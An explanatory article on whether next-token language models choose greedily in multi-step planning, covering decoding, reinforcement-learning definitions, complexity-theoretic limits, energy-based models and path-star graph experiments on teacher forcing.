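# When and why autoregressive language models make short-sighted choices in multi-step planning

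## What does it mean for a language model to choose greedily?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Companies use these models to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out jobs with many steps, such as booking a trip or drawing up a factory schedule. Many researchers suspect that writing one small piece at a time, without going back, makes the models choose the step that looks best now even when it makes the rest of the plan worse. Such choices are usually called "greedy", a term computer scientists used long before language models existed. People who study these models now apply it to several different faults.

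### How a model turns probabilities into text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that has just read "So long and thanks for". The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax converts those scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the book's toy vocabulary of four words, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Some rule then picks one token. The program adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network to get new probabilities. In this process, called autoregressive generation, each token depends on all the earlier ones. The model cannot change or delete earlier tokens, although it can write that its last sentence was wrong.

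Greedy decoding, the simplest rule for picking a token, always takes the most probable one, here "all", so the same input always yields the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "your" comes up about 15% of the time. A setting called temperature adjusts how random the draw is. The program divides the scores by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a low value exaggerates the differences between them. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

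Jurafsky and Martin add that, in practice, people use some form of sampling with large models instead of greedy decoding, because greedy decoding produces generic and often repetitive text. So if deployed models plan badly, greedy decoding is unlikely to be the main reason.

### A tree with two steps

A two-step example shows a flaw in greedy decoding. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Three tokens can follow A, with probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Two can follow B, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The probability of a sequence is the product of the token probabilities at each step.

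| Sequence | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, then its first option | 0.6 × 0.34 | 0.204 |
| A, then its second option | 0.6 × 0.33 | 0.198 |
| A, then its third option | 0.6 × 0.33 | 0.198 |
| B, then its first option | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.360 |
| B, then its second option | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.040 |

Greedy decoding takes A, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and then takes the best of what follows A. The resulting sequence has a probability of 0.204, while the most probable sequence, which starts with B, has 0.36. The probabilities of A and B do not show that A leads to a three-way split and B to a near certainty. Hugging Face's *How to generate text* (2020), a programming tutorial, has nearly the same tree with real words, in which greedy decoding produces "The nice woman" (0.20) and misses "The dog has" (0.36). The loss can also be small, as in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021),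 where the greedy sequence has a probability of 0.048 and a better one has 0.054.

Sampling from the tree produces the 0.36 sequence 36% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, that falls to about 30% because the lower temperature favors A at the first step. Greedy decoding never produces this sequence.

Beam search is a more systematic remedy that keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring partial sequences at each step instead of only one. If it keeps two, it extends both A and B and finds the sequence with probability 0.36. Hugging Face points out that beam search is not guaranteed to find the best sequence. In a larger tree, the start of that sequence can rank too low to keep. Beam search also needs a correction for length, because each extra token multiplies the sequence's probability by another number below one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common fix, which is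 to sum the log probabilities and divide by a power of the sequence's length.

The most probable text isn't necessarily a good plan. If most people on the internet give bad advice about a problem, the model's most probable continuation may well be bad advice too. Judging a plan also requires a measure of how good its outcome is.

### States, actions and a parcel

That quantity comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and reward. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto describe a decision problem in terms of states (the situations that can arise), actions (what one can do in each state) and rewards. Each action leads to the next state and yields a reward, which is a number. In the simplest case, the return is the sum of all the rewards in the sequence. The horizon is the number of steps that count.

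Suppose someone has two errands to do at eleven in the morning, and each takes an hour. The post office closes at noon, while the supermarket stays open until evening. Buying groceries is worth 3 points and posting a parcel is worth 2. The state is the time of day plus the errands still to do, the actions are the errands, and the horizon is two steps. Buying groceries first earns 3 points and then nothing, because the post office has closed. Posting the parcel first earns 2 points and then 3, for a return of 5.

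A greedy choice takes the action that scores best immediately, so it takes the groceries. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, write the rule as a formula:

π(s) = argmax over a of r(s, a, s′)

In state s, a greedy model takes the action a with the highest score r for that one step, where s′ is the state the action leads to. The formula includes nothing after s′. Lookahead means evaluating an action by working out what could follow it. One way is to simulate a continuation, called a rollout, from each candidate action and compare the total scores. Here, two two-step rollouts are enough to show that the parcel should come first.

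A language model that picks its next action by some internal score is short-sighted only if that score ignores consequences. Suppose a friend had worked out in advance the best return available after each first errand, 3 for groceries and 5 for the parcel. Someone who picked the larger number would be choosing greedily, in a sense, but would also be making the best choice. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that a greedy policy is optimal in the long run if the scores already account for all future rewards.

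### Four faults with one name

A greedy choice is a way of picking actions, unlike greedy decoding, which is a rule for picking tokens. People also use "greedy" or "myopic" to describe two other faults.

Greedy choice can mean too little exploration, a problem that arises when rewards are unknown and a model can discover them only by trying actions. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses "greediness" for a model's habit of overly favoring the best action among the few it has tried so far. A person who has visited two of the ten bakeries in town and always returns to the better one has the same habit. Today's visit doesn't limit where the person can go tomorrow, but the person lacks information about the other eight bakeries. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) lists exploration and planning as separate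 capabilities. Exploring means accepting a possibly worse result now in order to learn something, while planning means taking account of what a decision leads to later.

A language model can also be short-sighted in the sense that its internal horizon is short. As it writes, the model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, from which it derives its next-token probabilities. Researchers can test how much information these hidden states contain about text the model has yet to write. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small add-on networks to predict upcoming tokens and final answers from hidden states, and they describe the horizon they found as myopic. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a longer horizon in models trained to find paths, a task that requires looking further ahead. The horizon is a property of the model's computation,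 and knowing it is not enough to tell which actions the model will take.

Greedy decoding and short-sighted planning can occur separately. Suppose a model asked to order the two errands gives the word "Parcel" a probability of 0.7 as the start of its answer. Greedy decoding will then produce the far-sighted plan. Now suppose another model splits its probability evenly between "Groceries" and "Supermarket". Sampling will vary the wording from run to run, but every run will send the person to buy food first and leave the parcel at home.

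Krishnamurthy and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 choose repeatedly among five options with unknown payoffs. The only setup that explored successfully ran at a temperature of zero, meaning greedy decoding. A setup with a very similar prompt and a temperature of 1 picked the option with the best average so far in 88% of rounds, compared with 69% for the successful setup. Each setup had only ten runs, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but they show that randomness in the wording does not replace deliberate exploration.

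A model with a short internal horizon can still avoid greedy actions. Even if its hidden states carry information about little more than the next step, it can write down that the post office closes at noon, and that sentence then becomes part of the input for everything after it. Or it may have learned from many training examples to go first to whichever place closes first. It would then choose correctly without looking ahead at the moment of choice.

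Impatience is also different from a failure of planning, because it is a preference about time. Reinforcement learning often shrinks later rewards by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* offers a repeated choice between 1 point now with nothing on the next step, and nothing now with 2 points on the next step. Waiting is better with a discount factor of 0.9, the two choices are equal at 0.5, and taking the point now is better at 0. Someone who discounts steeply and takes the single point has made no mistake. The person who misses the post office has planned badly, because they wanted both errands done and chose an order that made it impossible.

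### The claim, and why people dispute it

The claim examined here is that language models tend to prefer actions that look good immediately over actions that serve the whole plan, because they write one token at a time and do not revise. Its supporters point to the limited computation a model can do before it commits to each token, and to how developers train these models. In teacher forcing, the standard method, the model learns to predict each token of a text from the correct earlier tokens, never from its own guesses. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that people too often confuse teacher forcing with autoregressive generation, in which the model continues from its own output. A model might learn a good plan but make a mistake while writing it out, or it might never learn the plan, and these two problems call for different remedies.

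There is a simple argument against the claim in its broadest form, and Bachmann and Nagarajan set it out before explaining why it does not satisfy them. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over whole sequences breaks down into a series of next-token probabilities:

P(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × … × P(rₙ | r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

That includes a distribution in which only the best plans have any probability. A model with that distribution would always begin its answer about the errands with the parcel, so writing one token at a time does not by itself force a model to be short-sighted. But this argument shows only that a far-sighted next-token predictor could exist. Only experiments can show whether ordinary training produces one.

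Much of the current dispute concerns chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer or action. Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. Wang and colleagues make the strong claim that this step-by-step reasoning is itself a kind of greedy policy, which scores each next step by how plausible it looks, and that neither better reasoning nor a wider beam search fixes this. Their description fits a model that considers one step, takes it and moves on, but it fits less well when a model writes that going to the supermarket first would mean finding the post office shut, because that sentence is a rollout in prose. We can't tell from the definition how often models write such sentences or whether they then act on them.

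The best models of 2026 also rival classical planners, which are search programs designed for planning, at finding valid plans. That is hard to reconcile with a general inability to plan. The models could still be choosing greedily, however, because a valid plan only has to reach its goal. If the goal is to have food in the house by evening, getting groceries first is a valid plan, but it still misses two of the five points.

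## Why is planning hard to do one token at a time?

The best defense of writing one token at a time is that this format doesn't rule out any plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the chain-rule defense. As the previous section explained, any distribution over complete responses can be written as a product of next-token probabilities. Sampling token by token from a model with exactly these probabilities produces each complete plan as often as the original distribution would. If that distribution contains only perfect plans, the model will write only perfect plans and never need to go back. As Bachmann and Nagarajan note, this requires a predictor with enough context, memory and computation to compute these probabilities, and most of the trouble with planning comes from failing to meet that requirement.

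### How much the first token depends on

Next-token probabilities look local, but they aren't. To get the probability of a first token, one has to add up the probabilities of all the complete sequences that begin with it:

P(r₁) = Σ P(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ), summed over every possible r₂, …, rₙ

Every later factor is a ratio of two sums like this one. In the two-step tree from the previous section, the 0.6 for A is 0.204 + 0.198 + 0.198, and the 0.4 for B is 0.36 + 0.04. That tree has only five sequences, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens, which is too many to add up one by one.

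For a distribution over perfect plans, the sum is above zero only if at least one perfect plan begins with that token. Computing the sum therefore also determines whether that opening can succeed. Suppose a person has twenty errands around a city, each with its own closing time. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and a model that answers directly starts by naming the first errand.

The first token of a plan is easier to choose when the problem has a shortcut and the model has learned it. For example, if every errand takes an hour and travel takes no time, always going next to the remaining place that closes first gets everything done on time if any order can. A model that has learned this rule can write the correct first token without considering any complete order. When travel takes time, the rule can fail because the place that closes first may be across town from everything else.

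### Problems where the first token is provably hard

For some problems, no efficient shortcut covers every case. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved this under a standard assumption, using a puzzle called boolean satisfiability. The puzzle gives a formula whose variables can each be 1 (true) or 0 (false), and asks for values that make the whole formula true. One of their examples is:

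(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)

The values 1101 make the formula true. Suppose each string in a distribution consists of a formula followed by values that satisfy it, with all the satisfying values for a formula equally likely. Checking a finished string is easy because one only has to plug in the values, but predicting the first digit after the formula is harder. Of the 16 possible assignments here, 11 satisfy the formula and 8 of those begin with 1, so the correct probability of a 1 is 8/11, or about 0.73. It is easy to go through 16 assignments, but a formula with 300 variables has about 10⁹⁰.

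The proof shows that a model with correct first-digit probabilities would also solve the puzzle. From any formula, we can build a new one that is true when a new first variable is 0 or the original formula is true. The new formula always has solutions that begin with 0, but it has solutions that begin with 1 only if the original formula has a solution. So the original formula has a solution exactly when the model gives 1 a probability above zero as the first digit. This problem, called satisfiability, is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest of the problems whose solutions are quick to check.

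The theorem rests on three exact conditions:

- The number of parameters grows at most polynomially with the length of the string (as some fixed power of it, for example).
- The time to compute each next-token probability also grows at most polynomially.
- NP does not lie inside P/poly, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with the help of a polynomial-sized string of advice for each input length.

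The advice represents the trained parameters. Since the definition doesn't limit where the advice comes from, the theorem covers models with unlimited training data and time. The third condition is stronger than P ≠ NP, a conjecture nobody has proved. In late November 2026, Aaronson (2026) described OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs of an algebraic relative of the conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post on a run of AI-generated proofs. These proofs do not establish the condition that Lin and colleagues need.

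Even approximating the correct next-token probabilities can be impossible for a model of this kind. Lin and colleagues also constructed a distribution for which no such model can stay within any constant factor of those probabilities, even if it uses randomness and only has to succeed two times in three. Using such a model to rank finished candidates can also fail. For some distributions, any compact autoregressive model that gives every possible string nonzero probability will rank certain impossible strings at least as high as possible ones.

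But these results describe the worst case as strings grow without limit. They show that a given kind of model must fail on some inputs, but not whether those inputs include a factory schedule with twenty jobs. Lin and colleagues also leave open whether most easy-to-check problems behave like their example. Under the same assumption, no efficient program can solve every satisfiability puzzle, so classical planners have a worst case too. However, a planner can keep running when a puzzle is hard and discard candidates that fail, while a standard autoregressive model has to commit to the first digit after a limited amount of computation.

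Each way around the theorem has a drawback. A lookup table with an entry for every possible input gives correct probabilities quickly, but its size grows exponentially with input length. A model that scores only finished strings can stay small, but sampling from it is slow. A model can also write hidden intermediate symbols before the visible answer, but then it takes a lot of computation to work out the total probability of that answer. In 2021, before written reasoning became standard, Lin and colleagues showed that hidden symbols add no power if they come after the answer, which explains why the reasoning has to come first.

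### What one pass through the network can compute

The transformer, the network design behind most large language models, can do much less computation per token than polynomial time allows. To produce a token, it sends the input through a fixed number of layers, which is called a forward pass. Each layer works on all the positions in the text at once, but a calculation that needs the result of an earlier one has to wait for a later layer. After the last layer, the model has to output its probabilities for the next token.

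Complexity theorists describe this limit with a class of circuits called TC⁰. These circuits have a fixed number of layers of simple gates, however long the input, and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. Some gates test whether enough of their inputs are on. In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such circuits can compute whatever a transformer computes in one pass, assuming that the transformer has a fixed number of layers and that the precision of its numbers grows only logarithmically with input length. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) describes this result.

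The result depends on the assumed precision. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), unlimited precision could make transformers significantly more powerful, though researchers widely regard it as unrealistic. With a constant number of bits, transformers fall to a weaker class, AC⁰, and cannot spread their attention evenly over a long enough text. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the original bound to precision far beyond what anyone could compute with in practice, so the limit does not depend on a narrow choice of rounding.

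*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) applies this kind of limit to planning. It cites a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on Markov decision processes, the framework of states, actions and rewards used to describe the two errands in the previous section. Theorists do not expect circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically to solve the problem of planning in such a process, let alone circuits of fixed depth. If we also assume that no shallow circuit for the problem exists, a transformer would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

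Unlike satisfiability, planning in a fully described Markov decision process takes an ordinary program only polynomial time. The limit on what a model can compute in one pass therefore applies to much easier problems than the theorem of Lin and colleagues does. But it still concerns what happens as problems grow, so a model with a hundred layers may be able to look several steps ahead in a small problem and fail only on longer ones.

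The model also does the same amount of computation for every token. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues point out in *Thinking into the Future* that each token comes from a single forward pass, even when a difficult token needs more computation. When a model lists twenty errands in order, the name of the first errand gets as many layers as the comma after it. A model that first writes T tokens of reasoning gets T passes in a row. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on what any transformer can do without the content of that reasoning, however it was trained. In the paper's experiments, the performance of models without their written reasoning fell to the calculated limit once the input was too large for their number of layers.

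### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole sequences

Adjusting a model's probabilities one token at a time can favor the wrong first step, even when those probabilities are correct. For example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to one. At the first step of the tree, squaring turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.36 and 0.16, and rescaling raises A's probability to 0.36 / 0.52, or about 0.69.

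If we instead square the probabilities of the five whole sequences, the squares for the three that begin with A add up to 0.0416 + 0.0392 + 0.0392 = 0.1200, and those for the two that begin with B add up to 0.1296 + 0.0016 = 0.1312. After rescaling, A has a probability of about 0.48 and B about 0.52, so B becomes more likely than A. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power makes the results of the two methods differ even more.

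| Probability that the first token is A | Unchanged | Squared | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening each token | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Sharpening whole sequences | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two methods differ in general and describe the belief that they are the same as a common misconception. With a power α, the weights for a next token xₜ are:

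token by token: (Σ p(whole sequence))^α

whole sequences: Σ (p(whole sequence)^α)

Both sums run over all the ways the text could continue after xₜ. Token-level sharpening adds up the probabilities of these continuations and then raises the total to the power, so a token with many mediocre continuations does well. Sharpening whole sequences raises each probability to the power before adding, which favors a token with a few very probable continuations. In a plan, token-level sharpening can therefore favor an opening that leaves many so-so options over one that leads to a single excellent route.

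Computing the second sum exactly would again mean going through every future. Karan and Du avoid this with Metropolis-Hastings, a standard statistical method. The model writes some text, then rewrites everything from a randomly chosen position onward, and their program keeps or rejects the new version. That choice depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two versions, with a correction for how likely the model was to write each one, so the sum over all sequences cancels out.

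Suppose the current text on the tree is A with its first option (0.204), and the model, sampling at its normal temperature, proposes B with its first option (0.36). With α = 2, the program always accepts this switch, but it accepts the reverse switch only about 57% of the time (0.204 / 0.36). After many proposals, the program produces sequences that begin with B more often than sequences that begin with A.

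Karan and Du tried this on three small models with α = 4. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The last column is for versions of the models trained with reinforcement learning on similar problems.

| Model | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Whole-sequence sharpening | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
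| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

Most of the improvement over plain sampling comes from low temperature alone. Taking whole sequences into account adds another 3 to 8 percentage points here, and 6 to 15 points on the programming test HumanEval. Doing so uses nearly nine times as many tokens as writing an answer once. So token-level and sequence-level preferences do differ in actual models, but the difference accounts for a modest part of their errors on these tests.

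None of the tests involve schedules or routes, and a probable text is not necessarily a good plan. Karan and Du found that an intermediate power worked best on mathematics, as one would expect if the most probable answer is often, but not always, right.

### Next-token scores that include the future

A more optimistic theory starts from models that score whole sequences. An energy-based model gives each complete response a single score, so it can score a plan as a whole. A response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. (The name comes from physics, where low energy corresponds to high probability.) As Dai and Du explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), many distributions are simpler to represent this way, but sampling from them takes much more computation.

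Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that the two kinds of model correspond one to one. They divide a response's total score into a reward r for each token and show that an autoregressive model produces the same distribution if its next-token scores q are:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), where V(s′) = log Σ exp q(s′, b), summed over every possible next token b

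Here s is the text so far, a is the next token, and s′ is the text with a added. V is the "soft value" of everything that could follow, and it is omitted when a ends the text. The softmax turns the scores q into probabilities.

In the errands example, a softmax over the immediate rewards alone, 3 points for groceries and 2 for the parcel, gives groceries a probability of 0.73. But if the groceries come first, the post office will be closed and the parcel will be worth 0. If the parcel comes first, the groceries will still be worth 3. Adding V therefore gives full scores of 3 + 0 = 3 for groceries and 2 + 3 = 5 for the parcel, and the probability of starting with the parcel is 0.88. A model with these scores accounts for later rewards even though it chooses one token at a time.

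"Soft" here means that V adds up all the futures, so many mediocre ones can outweigh one excellent one. The tree already satisfies the equation if each sequence's total score is the logarithm of its probability, and its most probable first token is still A. Looking ahead, as Blondel and colleagues use the term, means that the first token correctly reflects everything that could follow, but that token need not lead to the best ending.

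Doubling every total score is equivalent to squaring every sequence's probability. By the same theorem, there is an autoregressive model whose first-step probabilities are 0.48 for A and 0.52 for B. So ordinary next-token scores could in principle encode the preferences that Karan and Du reach by rewriting.

Blondel and colleagues defend the usual way of training. They prove that, if a model can represent any function, the best possible result of teacher forcing is the same distribution that the best energy-based model would learn. Nobody has to calculate V, because it is implicit in the correct next-token probabilities. On this view, trained models plan badly because the best result is hard to reach, not because the training objective is wrong. This is their reply to Bachmann and Nagarajan, who argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to plan. Resolving the dispute requires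 experiments with trained models.

The theorem is compatible with the hardness result because "any function at all" includes a table with a separate entry for every possible context. Lin and colleagues also allow such tables, and show only that they must be enormous for some problems. The conversion times that Blondel and colleagues give are similarly lopsided. Converting an autoregressive model into an energy-based one takes time proportional to the length of the text, but explicit conversion in the other direction takes time that grows exponentially with length.

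For models with imperfect scores, they prove that the KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between the two distributions, is at most 2T times the largest error in any next-token score, where T is the maximum length. For a 200-token plan and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 4. A KL divergence of 4 would mean that the two models' probabilities for a typical sequence differ by a factor of about 55. The bound depends on the largest error in any context, including contexts that almost never come up.

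Blondel and colleagues' experiments support the mathematics. Small autoregressive and energy-based transformers reached the same minimum, and their errors fell at nearly the same rate throughout training. But the experiments used tiny vocabularies and short sequences so that the program could add up every possible sequence exactly. They therefore can't show how well a model performs when summing over the future takes much more computation. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the next-token score has to include both the immediate reward and a possibly complex value for the future, and that the network computes this score from only the text so far.

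The distribution a model learned also may not match the situation in which people use it. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, accept the energy-based theory and ask why planning still looks short-sighted in use. They suggest that prompts written by people differ subtly from the text a model itself produces, which makes the model less certain which complete response fits. At first it relies on general habits, but as its own text accumulates, its implicit plan shifts toward what the user asked for.

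To test this, they gave two small models 64 random numbers from a bell curve and asked them to continue the list. With a true mean of 10, the first number from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged −1.9. When the list instead contained 64 numbers the model had generated earlier, the average was 9.4. Across the seven means tested, however, using the model's own numbers moved Llama's first number significantly closer to the true mean for three and significantly further away for two. The differences in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct were not significant. Continuing a list of random numbers is also very different from planning, but the experiment suggests that the first token can be less reliable than later ones, which is a problem in a plan where the first step rules out the most options.

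### Committing to a step without going back

If a model's next-token probabilities exactly matched those of perfect plans, it would never start a plan it couldn't finish, so being unable to revise wouldn't matter. It matters because real probabilities are inexact. A search program for satisfiability can set the first variable to 1, discover twenty steps later that this leads to a contradiction, and go back to try 0. It doesn't need to know the right value in advance. An autoregressive model, as Noci and colleagues describe it, has to commit to one choice at every step, which keeps it from exploring several continuations, so it has to compute beforehand what a search program could discover by trying.

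Revision and foresight can therefore partly replace each other. Karan and Du's sampler uses the same network as ordinary sampling, with the same single pass per token, but it finds better first steps by going back to revise earlier ones after seeing where they led. This can help only if the model assigns a lower probability to a completed bad plan than to a good one.

When a model planning a route for twenty errands picks the wrong first stop, we can test for several causes. The one-token-at-a-time format is not the cause, because correct next-token probabilities exist for any set of plans, although for some families of problems no model of reasonable size can represent them all. If the model chooses correctly when it can write out its working first, one pass was probably too little computation. If it chooses wrongly but reliably ranks a better order higher when shown both in full, it lacked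 a chance to revise. If it fails even when a simple rule such as "go first to the place that closes first" would work, training most likely never taught it the rule, since one pass is easily enough to apply it.

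## Does next-token training discourage looking ahead?

A network with enough capacity to plan may never learn to do so if its training offers an easier way to get most answers right. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing has this effect on tasks that require looking ahead. Their evidence comes from a puzzle that a person can solve in seconds, and researchers on both sides of the dispute have since used versions of it.

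### The path-star task

A path-star graph has several arms of equal length that leave one central node and never meet again. The nodes have random numbers as names. A small one with three arms could look like this:

- 7 → 3 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 5 → 1 → 8
- 7 → 2 → 6 → 0

The model does not see the arms laid out in order. It gets the connections, called edges, as shuffled pairs, followed by the start and the goal:

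9 4 | 7 5 | 2 6 | 7 3 | 1 8 | 6 0 | 7 2 | 5 1 | 3 9 | start 7, goal 8

The task is to write the arm that ends at the goal, here 7, 5, 1, 8. The only choice is the first node after the center, because the path doesn't branch after that. Three pairs begin with 7, and the numbers 3, 5 and 2 give no clue about which leads to 8. It is easier to start from the goal than to follow every arm to its end. The only pair ending in 8 begins with 1, and the only pair ending in 1 begins with 5, which is next to the center. A model therefore has to trace the path backward internally before it writes the first node after the center.

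The star task differs from the choice between the parcel and the groceries, where one errand gave a larger immediate reward. No arm of the star looks better than another, so a model that can't look ahead has to guess. The task can therefore show that a model fails to look ahead, but not that it prefers immediate rewards. If a task did offer an immediate reward, though, a model that can't look ahead would have nothing to weigh against it.

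### How the correct answers hide the task

Teacher forcing turns each training example into several predictions. In the example, the model sees the graph and 7, and has to predict 5. Then it sees 7, 5 and has to predict 1, and then it sees 7, 5, 1 and has to predict 8. The last two predictions need no planning, because the model can find the pair that begins with the node it has just seen and copy the other number.

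Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its trainer. More training data does not discourage the shortcut, because using it gives the right answer on every training example.

Once the model has learned to copy edges, it learns nothing more from predicting the later nodes. Only the first node still requires the backward search, and Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the indecipherable token. To predict it, the model has to chain several lookups, but the training signal only indicates whether the final result was right. If the model could perform any of ten operations at each of four steps, there would be 10,000 combinations, and a chain with three correct steps and one wrong one would still end at an arbitrary node. The error therefore doesn't shrink as training gets closer to the solution.

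Bachmann and Nagarajan show that the search takes exponential time under certain assumptions, and they list cases where those assumptions fail. For example, the path-star task repeats the same lookup, so a network already biased toward repeating a single operation would have only ten possibilities to try.

Planning still gives a lower training loss than guessing. On new graphs with three arms, a model that copies edges and guesses the first node has an average loss of ln 3, or about 1.1, on that node, while a model that plans has a loss of zero. Blondel and colleagues argue that the difficulty is getting training to reach the lower loss.

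### What the trained models did

To test the argument, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs of a single shape, with random names and shuffled edges, and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. They used GPT-Mini, a small transformer trained from scratch; GPT-2 large, an older OpenAI model pretrained on ordinary text; and Mamba, a recurrent network. They trained the models until they reproduced the training answers perfectly, and ran those that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data in case they learned to solve new graphs only late in training.

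On new graphs, all three models did about as well as picking an arm at random, which gives an accuracy of 1/d for d arms. They scored between 48.5% and 49.8% with two arms of five nodes, counting the center, and between 8.1% and 10.3% with ten arms. Since they had fitted the training graphs perfectly, they must have memorized the first nodes there without learning how to find them.

In a further, direct test for the shortcut, the researchers wrote a randomly chosen neighbor of the center as the first node and let the model continue. The models followed the given arm to its end in 96% to 100% of cases, whether or not it led to the goal, except on graphs with twenty arms, which they struggled to fit at all. In the example, a model that starts with 7, 3 would continue with 9, 4, even though the goal is 8. When the researchers supplied the correct first node, GPT-Mini almost always finished the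 path, even on arms of 40 nodes. So the failure differs from the gradual build-up of small errors over a long answer.

Bachmann and Nagarajan then changed the training in three ways. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 large in percent.

| Graph | Random guess | Standard training | First node only | Answer hidden | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
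| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Reversing the path gives 8, 1, 5, 7, which is the order of the backward search. Each step is then a single lookup, and even the small models learned the reversed task on all but the twenty-arm graphs. So the networks can learn the operation that the task requires. But the reversed answer is a written record of the search, so this success doesn't show that a network can do the whole search before writing anything.

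A better test of that is what Bachmann and Nagarajan call teacherless training, which replaces each correct earlier node with a meaningless dummy symbol, so the model has to predict the entire path from the graph alone. Trained this way, GPT-2 large solved most of the graphs nearly perfectly, and it learned the nodes near the goal before those near the center. A single pass through the network is therefore enough to find the first node on these graphs. But the method is unreliable. GPT-2 large could not fit the training data on the hardest graphs, GPT-Mini succeeded only on the smallest graph, and Mamba never succeeded.

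Training on the first node alone also removes the shortcut, since there are no later nodes to copy, but accuracy stays at chance. The shortcut therefore hurts training because the model learns to copy the later nodes, which could have served as intermediate steps of the search.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens in fiction. A writer has to settle on a backstory before introducing the conflict that depends on it, but a model that already has the backstory can predict the resolution without learning how the author planned it. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. They did find that hiding the answer helped a small model learn three-digit addition from fewer examples.

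### Is next-token prediction to blame?

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, calls the broader claim unfounded, or at least extremely limited. Frydenlund first reproduced the failure. A small transformer trained on 100 million fresh graphs still could not solve a graph of nine nodes, so memorizing a limited training set is not the whole explanation. Frydenlund then made a series of small changes to the training and found that several of them made the task learnable:

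- hiding or replacing a random selection of the earlier nodes in the answer
- naming a random node on the arm as the goal, instead of always the last one
- mixing graphs with arms of different lengths
- training on certain branching trees and testing on stars

According to Frydenlund, these changes work because they break the search into smaller problems of the same kind. Suppose the 5 in the example is hidden when the model has to predict 1. The model can't copy the edge that leaves 5, but it can take one step back from 8, which is the first half of the search it needs to predict 5. Naming a nearer goal has the same effect, because the model can learn a one-step search before it needs a two-step one. Frydenlund thinks training doesn't have to prevent the shortcut, as long as it includes these easier versions.

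None of the changes scaled well. Frydenlund tested at most five arms and fifteen nodes per arm, and success became rarer as either number grew. Details unrelated to planning also mattered. With a fixed training set and the original formatting, varying the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs.

In another of Frydenlund's experiments, models had to list the first node of every arm together with the node at its end before giving the answer. They learned to find and sort the first nodes, but only 4 of 80 runs solved the task, because the models could not match the first nodes to the ends. This matching requires no choice between arms, so Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm, not planning. That is a fair objection to calling the failure a planning failure, but lookahead requires working out where a first step leads, so the result does little to ease concerns about short-sighted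 choices.

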